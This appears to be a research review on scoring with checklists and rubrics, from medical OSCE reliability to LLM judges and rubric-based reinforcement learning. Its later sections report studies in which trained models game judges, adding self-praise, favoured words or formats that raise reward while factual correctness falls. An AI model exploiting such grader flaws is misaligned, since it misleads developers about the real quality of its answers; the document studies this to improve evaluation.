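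If checklists don't make an OSCE reliable, something else must. van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, argue that it is sampling. A doctor who handles chest pain well may handle headache badly, so a score based on one or two cases says little about the next case. An OSCE covers many cases and usually has a different examiner at each station, so the luck of a particular case or examiner averages out. Their comparison of reliability by testing time includes these three methods:

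| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Oral exam about patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Short oral exam after watching the trainee with a real patient | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Each row comes from a single study, and the designs differ, so van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against using the figures to decide which exam format is best. The figures show that a much less structured exam can be as reliable as an OSCE of the same length, and that a one-hour OSCE is too short to be reliable, even with carefully written checklists.

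Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested whether a checklist adds anything to an expert's rating by having 53 surgical residents perform eight simulated operations. For each operation, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating. Reliability across operations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the rating that followed it and 0.85 for the rating on its own. The checklist accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the first surgeon's rating raised that to 71%. Filling in the checklist first did not make the ratings more reliable or valid.

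Checklists did much better here than in the psychiatry study. Their scores tracked training fairly well, though less closely than the ratings did.

### The evidence that checklists do nearly as well

By the time Wood and Pugh reviewed the question, the superiority of ratings over checklists had become what they called "doctrine", although it rested mainly on the two psychiatry stations of 1999. Larger bodies of evidence suggest a smaller advantage.

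Wood and Pugh draw on a systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues (2015), which covers 45 studies that used both a checklist and a global rating to assess health professionals in simulations. The review pooled the reliability figures:

| Consistency between | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Items | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed about equally well with either format. The ratings were more consistent across items and stations, though the figure of 0.66 comes from only four studies and is very uncertain. In 25 studies, the two formats did not differ in how well they separated levels of training, while seven others favoured ratings and two favoured checklists.

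Across 16 of the studies, checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76 on average. Rater error limits how closely two scores can correlate, and with reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.81 the classical limit is √(0.78 × 0.81), or about 0.79. By this rough calculation, the two formats measured almost the same thing, but the calculation assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If one examiner fills in both forms, her mistakes can affect both scores and raise the correlation.

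Individual exams can also differ greatly from the average. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores for 144 trainees had a correlation of only 0.19 with a global rating. The global rating correlated weakly but significantly with a knowledge test (0.27), while the checklist's correlation with the test (0.14) was not significant. The checklist was unreliable in that course, so it was unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure.

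Wood and Pugh then ran the most direct test of the doctrine, using three annual OSCEs for internal medicine residents at the University of Ottawa. Each exam had nine stations and 73 to 86 residents in their first to fourth year of training. For each station, they put the checklist scores and ratings on the same scale and checked whether each rose from year to year.

Wood and Pugh found that ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one of the 27 stations. At 13 stations, both rose equally. They concluded that checklists can capture increasing expertise and that the choice between checklists and ratings should depend on the purpose of the exam.

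Wood and Pugh's design made it hard to find a difference. The same examiner completed both forms, as they acknowledge, and may have ticked more boxes for a resident who made a good impression. "Equally" also means only that the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant, and with about 80 residents spread over four years, a modest difference could easily go undetected. Even so, if the reversal of 1999 were typical, it should have appeared in at least one of the 27 stations.

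### Why the results may differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the checklists contain. Wood and Pugh suggest that checklists have improved since the 1990s, when they often listed everything a candidate could ask or do. The Ottawa checklists focused on key features, the steps that matter most in a given case.

*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) tested this kind of improvement. Teachers at four Chicago-area medical schools wrote six cases with about 20 checklist items each. Four clinicians then picked out the items that help decide between the competing diagnoses. For a patient with chest pain, for example, such an item might be whether the pain gets worse with exertion. The researchers compared 155 final-year students' scores on the short and long lists.

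| Measure | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the marks (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Item discrimination is how closely success on an item correlates with overall success. Internal consistency rose here, although removing items normally lowers it. The clinicians had chosen the items for their diagnostic value, not their statistics, so the rise is evidence about the items' content. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform thoroughness items "without thinking" and that these items add construct-irrelevant variance.

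The figures support that conclusion indirectly. The short lists gave more consistent scores and more accurate marks, but the figures don't compare the scores with an outside measure of reasoning. The improvement in generalizability, an estimate of how well scores would hold up with other cases, was also very small. Still, the study improved agreement by asking better questions while keeping the checklist format.

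Weights can also separate essential items from routine ones. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020, *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*) studied a final-year exam at the University of Leeds that let examiners distinguish "done" from "done well" and gave more marks to important items. Acknowledging the strain on a patient's carer, for instance, could earn 0, 2 or 4 marks, while adequate hand hygiene earned 0 or 2. Some items combined several small steps into one judgment. The researchers rescored the exam with every item worth 0 or 1.

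Eight candidates, or 3% of the total, got a different pass or fail decision with weighted scoring than with simple scoring. If the borderline group is about a tenth of all candidates, as Homer and colleagues assume, and all eight belong to it, the choice of scheme changed the decision for about 30% of that group. Reliability barely changed, from 0.68 with simple scoring to 0.69 with weights. The variance shared between checklist scores and examiners' overall grades rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

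Weights barely affect statistics for a whole group but can decide the result for individuals near the pass mark, which helps to explain why earlier researchers often dismissed them as not worth the trouble. The rescoring also removed partial credit, giving nothing for "done" and a full mark for "done well", so Homer and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from the weights. Finer scales may help in other exams too. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound with 45 physicians, used a five-point scale for each checklist item. Both the checklist and the global rating separated levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable.

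How well checklists work also depends on the task. In a heart scan or an operation, even experts must do many of the steps, so they have less room for shortcuts than in a psychiatric interview. Surgery and endoscopy account for 30 of the 45 studies in the systematic review, which may be one reason checklists did well in that review. Checklists may work less well for history-taking. Pell and colleagues (2015) report that the main US licensing exam dropped its history-taking checklist because it separated candidates poorly.

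In Ottawa, scores rose with training at 10 of 12 structured oral stations, where residents had to gather information, reach a diagnosis and plan treatment. Scores rose at only 3 of 12 physical examination stations and none of the 3 communication stations. A station where neither score rises can't show which format better detects expertise. Residents may have learned most examination skills before the first year the study covered.

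The studies also covered different ranges of expertise. Hodges and colleagues included doctors who had finished their training, while Wood and Pugh stopped at fourth-year residents. If shortcuts develop mainly through years of practice, checklist scores could rise during training and fall later, and both studies would be right. The difficulty of the stations may also have contributed to the different results, because the 1999 stations were designed for clerks and the Ottawa stations for fourth-year residents.

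A rating form that uses the same few general scales for every case can leave out much of what a particular case requires. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, suggests that generic scales may represent clinical expertise too narrowly. If so, the method that many critics of checklists prefer has the problem Messick called construct underrepresentation.

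### From exam rooms to AI answers

The 1999 reversal is less likely in written AI answers. In a 15-minute interview, routine questions take time from other things, so an expert has good reason to skip them. A language model can usually add another warning or fact without leaving something else out. A strong model can therefore earn both the routine and the important points, and the greater danger is that a weaker model also earns the routine points and scores nearly as high. Experts' shortcuts could still lose points when the best answer is short, as with Answer A in the warfarin example, or when a chatbot has to interview a patient over several turns.

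The distinction between discriminating and thorough items applies more directly to rubrics for AI outputs. In the warfarin example, "states that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin" is a discriminating item and "mentions INR monitoring" is not. The two are equally easy to mark, so a rubric author can choose the discriminating one without reducing agreement between graders.

Testing an AI on another question costs much less than testing a medical student at another station. PRBench has far more questions than any OSCE has stations, so developers who compare two models' average scores can tolerate criteria on which graders sometimes disagree. But adding questions doesn't remove the effect of preferences that all graders share, and it doesn't help someone who needs a trustworthy score for a single answer.

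Wilkinson's examiners had to watch a student and a checklist at the same time. A judge model can reread a written answer for every criterion, so a long rubric need not distract it in the same way. But the case for global ratings is based on expert examiners, such as the qualified surgeons in the study by Regehr and colleagues, so it doesn't directly support using a language model's overall impression of an answer. A developer would have to compare that impression with experts' judgments before relying on it.

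The difficulty of the 1999 stations may also have a parallel in rubrics for AI outputs. Once most models cover a rubric's basic points, the rubric resembles a checklist written for students but applied to experienced doctors. The remaining differences in score may then depend mainly on which models mention the routine items.

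## Do automatic graders let irrelevant features into the score?

The dangerous warfarin answer earns a point for its headings because the rubric has a bad criterion that rewards them, so a judge model that awards the point is applying the rubric correctly. A judge can also misapply a good criterion. For example, it might mark "states that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin" as met because an answer sounds confident, even though the answer states the opposite.

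Irrelevant features affect the score in both cases, but the remedies differ. A more accurate judge would correct the second mistake but would still give the point for headings. Only changing the rubric can remove that point.

### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

To detect construct-irrelevant variance, researchers change only a feature of the answer that should not affect its score, such as the layout, and compare the grader's scores before and after. Comparing answers from different models is less conclusive, because the neater answers may also be the better ones.

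If the judge's scores differ between the two versions, experts can score both against the same criteria. If the experts' scores differ in the same way, the criteria reward the feature. If only the judge's scores differ, the judge is misapplying the criteria.

A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass this test, so researchers also need edits that should change the mark. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of automated tests for judges, includes both kinds. Some edits reformat, paraphrase, lengthen or shorten an answer, while others make the answer violate the rubric but keep its topic and structure.

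Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a measure for each kind of edit. If $J(x)$ is the judge's mark for answer $x$, then

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(x_{\text{irrelevant edit}})\big), \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(x_{\text{relevant edit}})\big)$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ is its sensitivity. A valid judge needs both to be high, and a high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the other.

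The size of an edit doesn't show whether it should change the score. Changing "strengthens" to "weakens" in the warfarin answer makes the advice wrong, while rewording a whole paragraph may leave the advice unchanged. The criterion matters too, since a more formal style is irrelevant to accuracy but relevant to tone.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With cut-offs set to keep invariance at or above 0.90, the judges reached an invariance of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. They were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been made more certain.

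The cut-off explains part of the low sensitivity, because a judge that changes its verdict more readily catches more real changes but also raises more false alarms. The result also covers only one narrow quality and deliberately small edits. Still, a developer who tested these judges only on irrelevant edits would have concluded that they were excellent.

### A scoring system that mostly passed

In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (March 2026), Cole Walsh and Rodica Ivan evaluated a system that scores students' short written answers. The test describes a conflict, such as two friends disagreeing about how to run a group project, and asks how the student would handle it. It is meant to measure skills such as collaboration, so spelling and vocabulary are irrelevant. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family identify features of each answer, and a regression trained on human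 ratings turns those features into a score from 1 to 5.

Walsh and Ivan took 545 responses, averaging 54 words, and rescored all of them after each change. The last column of the table gives Cohen's $d$, the change in the average score measured in standard deviations. The reading levels are US school grades.

| Change to the responses | Average score | Effect ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
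| Whole response pasted in twice | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Reading level lowered from grade 10.5 to 3.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Reading level raised to grade 13.2 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
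| Response to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Response to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

The system was robust to most of the irrelevant edits. Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer without affecting the average score, and duplicating the whole response lowered it. In an earlier test of a system without large language models, duplication had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Spelling errors had little effect until the text was barely legible. Walsh and Ivan cite research in which spelling errors greatly affected human raters' scores, so an automatic grader may be fairer than people on this feature.

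Scores rose slightly with reading level, but the simplest versions averaged only 42 words, so the rewriting may have removed some substance along with the long words.

The stock sentence, which promises a respectful and non-judgmental approach, raised scores the most. If the system is designed to reward signs of respect, it detected one correctly, so the fault may lie in the criterion rather than the detection. Walsh and Ivan acknowledge that such phrases may contain some relevant information.

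How much an effect of 0.16 matters depends on who uses the phrase. If half of the test-takers add it, regardless of their skill, it accounts for about $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.16^2 = 0.006$ of the variance in scores. But if one chatbot always adds the phrase and another never does, the first gains 0.16 standard deviations on every question.

The relevant edits in the last two rows of the table lowered the score, as they should, but responses to the wrong question kept about two thirds of their points above the minimum score when both questions tested the same skill. A student can show collaboration in general without addressing the conflict in the question, just as a chatbot can list signs of bleeding without identifying the one the patient has.

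These results come from one system and one test, and both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test. The experiments also used students' responses rather than AI outputs. Chatbots rarely misspell words, but they vary in their use of headings, disclaimers and confident language, which the experiments did not cover. A long research report has far more room for padding than a 54-word response. Fitting the regression to human ratings tended to discourage weight on features that human raters ignored, a safeguard that is missing when a rubric author sets the weights by hand.

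### Vague questions invite substitutes

Without written criteria, a judge's mark depends on how the judge interprets the question. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a preliminary draft from January 2026, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues had a language model act as an investor and compare the same two start-up descriptions. They asked it which was "more likely to succeed", "a better idea" or "better written", with 20 runs for each wording.

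The results for success and idea quality differed by only 0.3 percentage points, while the results for writing quality differed from both by 12 to 13 points. Camuffo and colleagues conclude that, without an explicit rubric, the model substitutes whatever the wording suggests. They warn that it can score fluency or promotional language instead of the intended quality.

A question about writing should get a different answer from one about success, so the shift is not in itself an error. The match between success and idea quality is more suspicious, because a good idea can fail for lack of money or customers. But there was only one pair of texts, and the better idea may also have had the better prospects.

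Other results from the same draft show more clearly how unstable a vague judgment can be. Rewording the success question without changing its meaning moved the results by up to 28 points, more than switching the question to writing quality did. Asking the model to answer as the founder instead of an investor moved them by 16 points. Naming Elon Musk or Peter Thiel as a backer, instead of an unknown person, moved them by about 13 points.

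A famous backer may improve a start-up's chances, so the backer's name is arguably relevant to success but not to the quality of the business. The question does not specify what the model should take into account, so it is unclear whether the model made a mistake.

The best argument for explicit criteria is that other people can see them and object to them. When the question is vague, the judge may score a substitute for the intended quality, one that nobody can see and that changes with the wording. A rubric author who uses a substitute has to write it down. Camuffo and colleagues also recommend giving concrete examples for every point on a rating scale.

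### How well do judges mark clear criteria?

Explicit criteria help only if the judge follows them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* with a test set they built, RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items consists of an AI output, one criterion and a human label of met or unmet. The outputs are research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and records of AI agents working on software, averaging about 49,000.

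The team tested 18 models as judges and measured their balanced accuracy. This is the average of the percentage of met criteria that a judge marks as met and the percentage of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Random guessing would average 50%. The table shows the best score in each category and the median of all 18 models.

| Output | What the criteria cover | Best judge | Median judge |
|---|---|---|---|
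| Research report | Format: structure and presentation | 96 | 94 |
| Research report | Numbers: counts, dates, limits | 94 | 91 |
| Research report | Facts: claims and evidence | 94 | 89 |
| Research report | Logic: reasoning and conditions | 96 | 87 |
| Coding record | Task: the requested result | 87 | 81 |
| Coding record | Planning: tracking of progress | 93 | 81 |
| Coding record | Tools: correct use of tools | 90 | 76 |
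| Coding record | Rules: system and project rules | 89 | 76 |

Most judges were weakest on logic and facts in the research reports, and on tools and rules in the coding records. A developer with an average judge would therefore get more trustworthy marks from criteria about format than from criteria about reasoning. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest judge on research reports, which scored 96 on both.

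Overall, the best judges reached 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding. Two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because the final labels came from settling disagreements between those same two groups.

Peng and colleagues found that judges made two common mistakes, which were accepting partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one condensed example, a coding assistant has secret instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a secret key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule. The judge still marks the criterion about not revealing the instructions as met, because the assistant kept the key secret. Accepting partial evidence could favour long answers, which touch on more topics, although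 the study did not test this.

A mark can depend on which other criteria the judge sees. On coding records, giving a judge four or five criteria at once lowered the score of every model tested, often by more than ten points. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority mark helped for the first three to five votes, but further votes made little difference.

RuVerBench measures only how often judges misapply clear criteria. Its team removed the roughly 6% of original criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. The labels record whether an output meets a criterion, not whether the criterion is good, so a judge with a perfect score on RuVerBench would still give the dangerous warfarin answer 10 out of 10.

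Weak judges can fail even on explicit criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used a model to write one answer that met a HealthBench criterion and one that violated it. Their judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, gave the two answers different marks in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the judge changed its mark in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

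Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's marks from the criteria alone, without the answers, and it did better than chance. This could be harmless, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. They deny that the problem is limited model capacity, but they tested only one judge. In RuVerBench, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model about as old as that judge, scored 51.6 on research reports, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1, so the failure is probably much less severe in current judges.

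### Why agreement between judges can mislead

A second judge is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether decision models make different mistakes from ordinary judge models. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted mark and writes no text, while an ordinary judge model can reason before it answers. The study compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It found that the decision models were cheaper and faster but made mistakes in the same places as the language models.

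The judges marked 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine collections with human marks. In seven of these collections, most criteria used a scale, such as 1 to 5, and the judges agreed more with each other than with people in all seven. For a collection of chatbot replies, a version of kappa for ordered levels averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 mistakes Jev was most confident about in each of the seven collections. The three language models gave 252 marks on these 84 cases and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 50%. For the Decider, the observed rate was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes.

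A simplified calculation shows why this weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose two judges each give the right yes-or-no mark 80% of the time. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second column, one judge repeats 90% of the other's errors.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Judges disagree | 0.32 | 0.04 |
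| Agreement between judges | 68% | 96% |
| Chance that a mark is right if both judges give it | 94% | 81% |

A matching mark from a second judge raises the chance that the first judge's mark is right from 80% to 94% if their errors are independent, but by only about one percentage point if they share errors, even though the judges then agree much more often. In practice too, Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel of judges that was significantly more accurate than its best member.

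Judges can share mistakes even when they apply the criteria correctly. In a set of essays by English learners, human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models did so in more than 4.2%. The raters had the original instructions, but the judges had the researchers' own version of the rubric. If the raters followed conventions that this version leaves out, the judges may have correctly applied incomplete criteria. Shared training data could also explain the pattern, and the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

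Some of the mistakes may also be matters of opinion. Where several people marked each case, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

RuVerBench seems to contradict these findings because most errors were made by only one judge in a pair, but the errors still probably overlapped more than chance predicts. Among three leading judges, the errors of any two overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding, and Peng and colleagues conclude that each judge has its own profile of mistakes. Because these judges make few errors, however, independent errors would rarely coincide. If overlap means the share of all errors by either judge that both make, chance alone would produce roughly 4% on reports and 7% on coding.

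The remaining difference between the studies may come from the criteria. RuVerBench uses clear yes-or-no criteria, while most criteria in the other study are scored on a scale and leave more room for interpretation. If so, a second judge is probably more useful when the criteria are clear, though it still can't reveal a bad criterion.

Comparing judges with people is a better check, but human marks can reflect irrelevant features too. Chen and colleagues also examined five public collections of labels and found that programs using only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels. For one of the collections, RewardBench's designers had tried to prevent this by ensuring that the better answer in each pair was never the longer one, so choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of pairs.

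Rao and Callison-Burch report a similar problem with answers to questions from Reddit. Someone who knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer could match 68.1% of the human marks, and no judge did significantly better. ChatGPT's answers may have been better, so this doesn't prove that the raters were biased. But a judge could match those marks just as often by recognising ChatGPT's style, without assessing the answers against the criteria.

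## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. If a rubric gives a point for headings, some models may rank slightly too high in a test, but a model trained on that rubric learns to add headings to every answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For open-ended questions, a judge model marks the answer against a rubric, and the weighted score becomes the reward.

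Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 16, and the judge gives each answer a score $R_i$. The method then converts each score into an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

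### The reported gains

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini did the marking. For comparison, the team trained the same model with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%.)

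The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because its multiple-choice questions have right answers. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the larger gain there may partly reflect habits that this judge scores highly.

The best variant showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate marks. It also narrowly beat a judge that compared each answer with the reference answer. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each question.

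Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a large model write checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. It then used the checklists to score pairs of answers from a smaller model, with help from programs for requirements that code can check exactly. The team trained the smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring answer, a simpler method than GRPO. They also tried two reward models, which learn from people's preferences to give an answer one overall score, and the same large model without a checklist. The table shows scores on four test sets.

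| Source of the reward | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five test sets (IFEval, FollowBench, InFoBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval). But the largest gains came on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether answers satisfy listed requirements, much like the checklists. The Skywork reward model did better than the checklists on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare whole answers to everyday requests.

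In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts also preferred the research plans a model wrote after rubric training to those it wrote before, in 70.0% of their judgments (±5.3 points).

### Why training can widen a small gap

In early experiments with checklists, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. This is reward hacking, which *RubricArmor* (2026), following earlier work, defines as an increase in an imperfect reward that lowers the true objective. The team responded by adding a criterion to every checklist to check whether the answer addressed the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suited the context.

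*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. This is nearly the same division as $X = T + I + E$ in the earlier discussion of agreement. The paper defines reward hacking as training that raises average bias while average quality stagnates or falls.

GRPO can give a small bias a large effect because it compares one model's answers to one question, which usually differ much less in soundness than answers from different models. Suppose all 16 answers to the warfarin question get the pharmacology right, and half earn an extra point out of ten for headings. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, then $\mu$ is 0.65, $\sigma$ is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If another group split in half over a correctness criterion worth six points, the advantages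 would also be +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. The one point for headings therefore has as much effect on training as the six points for correctness.

Training can also break the correlation between a feature and quality. Ordinary answers that mention many relevant things may well be better, because mentioning them takes knowledge of the subject. But a model can learn to mention more things without learning how they fit together.

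To study how models find such shortcuts, Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately built a bias into the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, a set format, a blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions, once with each feature. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The model rewarded for self-praise on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

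On the instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit the favoured words after 116 training steps, but took 478 steps to exploit self-praise. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was much less common. The pattern is tentative because there were only six successful runs, but it suggests that models first learn to exploit irrelevant features that accompany quality in ordinary answers. Developers are also least likely to notice these features. The bonus was as large as the score that the team counted as success, so models probably need longer to exploit most real biases.

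### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) looked for reward hacking without adding any bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

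A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's marks were not used in training, so a gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score comes from the training judge. The table compares the two training judges with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model.

| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly marked as met, medicine | Wrongly marked as met, science |
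|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The weak judge looked less bad when compared with human experts' marks on answers from older GPT-4 models. In medicine, its macro F1 was 0.763, while the strong judge reached 0.802 and the panel members 0.797 to 0.809. A developer who saw only these figures might reasonably have chosen the weak judge because it was cheaper.

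To measure what the model learned to exploit, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judge's marks every 25 training steps. For each criterion $k$ of each test question, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge now marks it as met but did not at the previous check. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it as unmet. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

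Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the whole panel rejects the first. The exploitation rate is 3/6, or 50%. If even one panel member had accepted the first criterion, the rate would be zero.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

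By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the rubric weight the model newly gained came from criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. This share followed the same course in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

The rate is a share of new credits, so it can also rise because the model has run out of real improvements. A judge changes some marks by mistake from one check to the next, and these mistakes make up more of the new credits once progress slows. But random changes would go in both directions, so they can't explain why the weak judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

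The loss was milder on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above its score before training. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The weak judge's score gave no reason to stop training at step 200, but the trained model's probabilities did. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then calculated how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. A smaller difference means that the model's normal answers are closer to those it writes with the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

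### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 marks that a training judge had given and the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of error | Share | A criterion the judge wrongly marks as met |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Recommends an INR test and explains its timing", when the answer only recommends the test |
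| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | "States that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin", when the answer only says to watch for bleeding |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | "Names CYP2C9 as the enzyme involved", when the answer only mentions liver enzymes |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect basic limits of marking against a rubric rather than one model's blind spots.

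How people or models write criteria probably contributes too. In 32.9% of the cases, the judge checked only one of a criterion's two conditions. PRBench requires each criterion to cover exactly one aspect, which would have ruled out many of these criteria. Splitting criteria would do less to prevent the other two kinds of cases.

### The trained model wins with the rubric and loses without it

To test whether a stronger judge was enough to solve the problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but graders from the same three models preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they did not have it.

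Accurate grading doesn't solve this problem, because the best graders in the study also preferred the trained model when they used the rubric. The rubric itself gives more points to answers that the same graders consider worse when they judge without it.

The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the change when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

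| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
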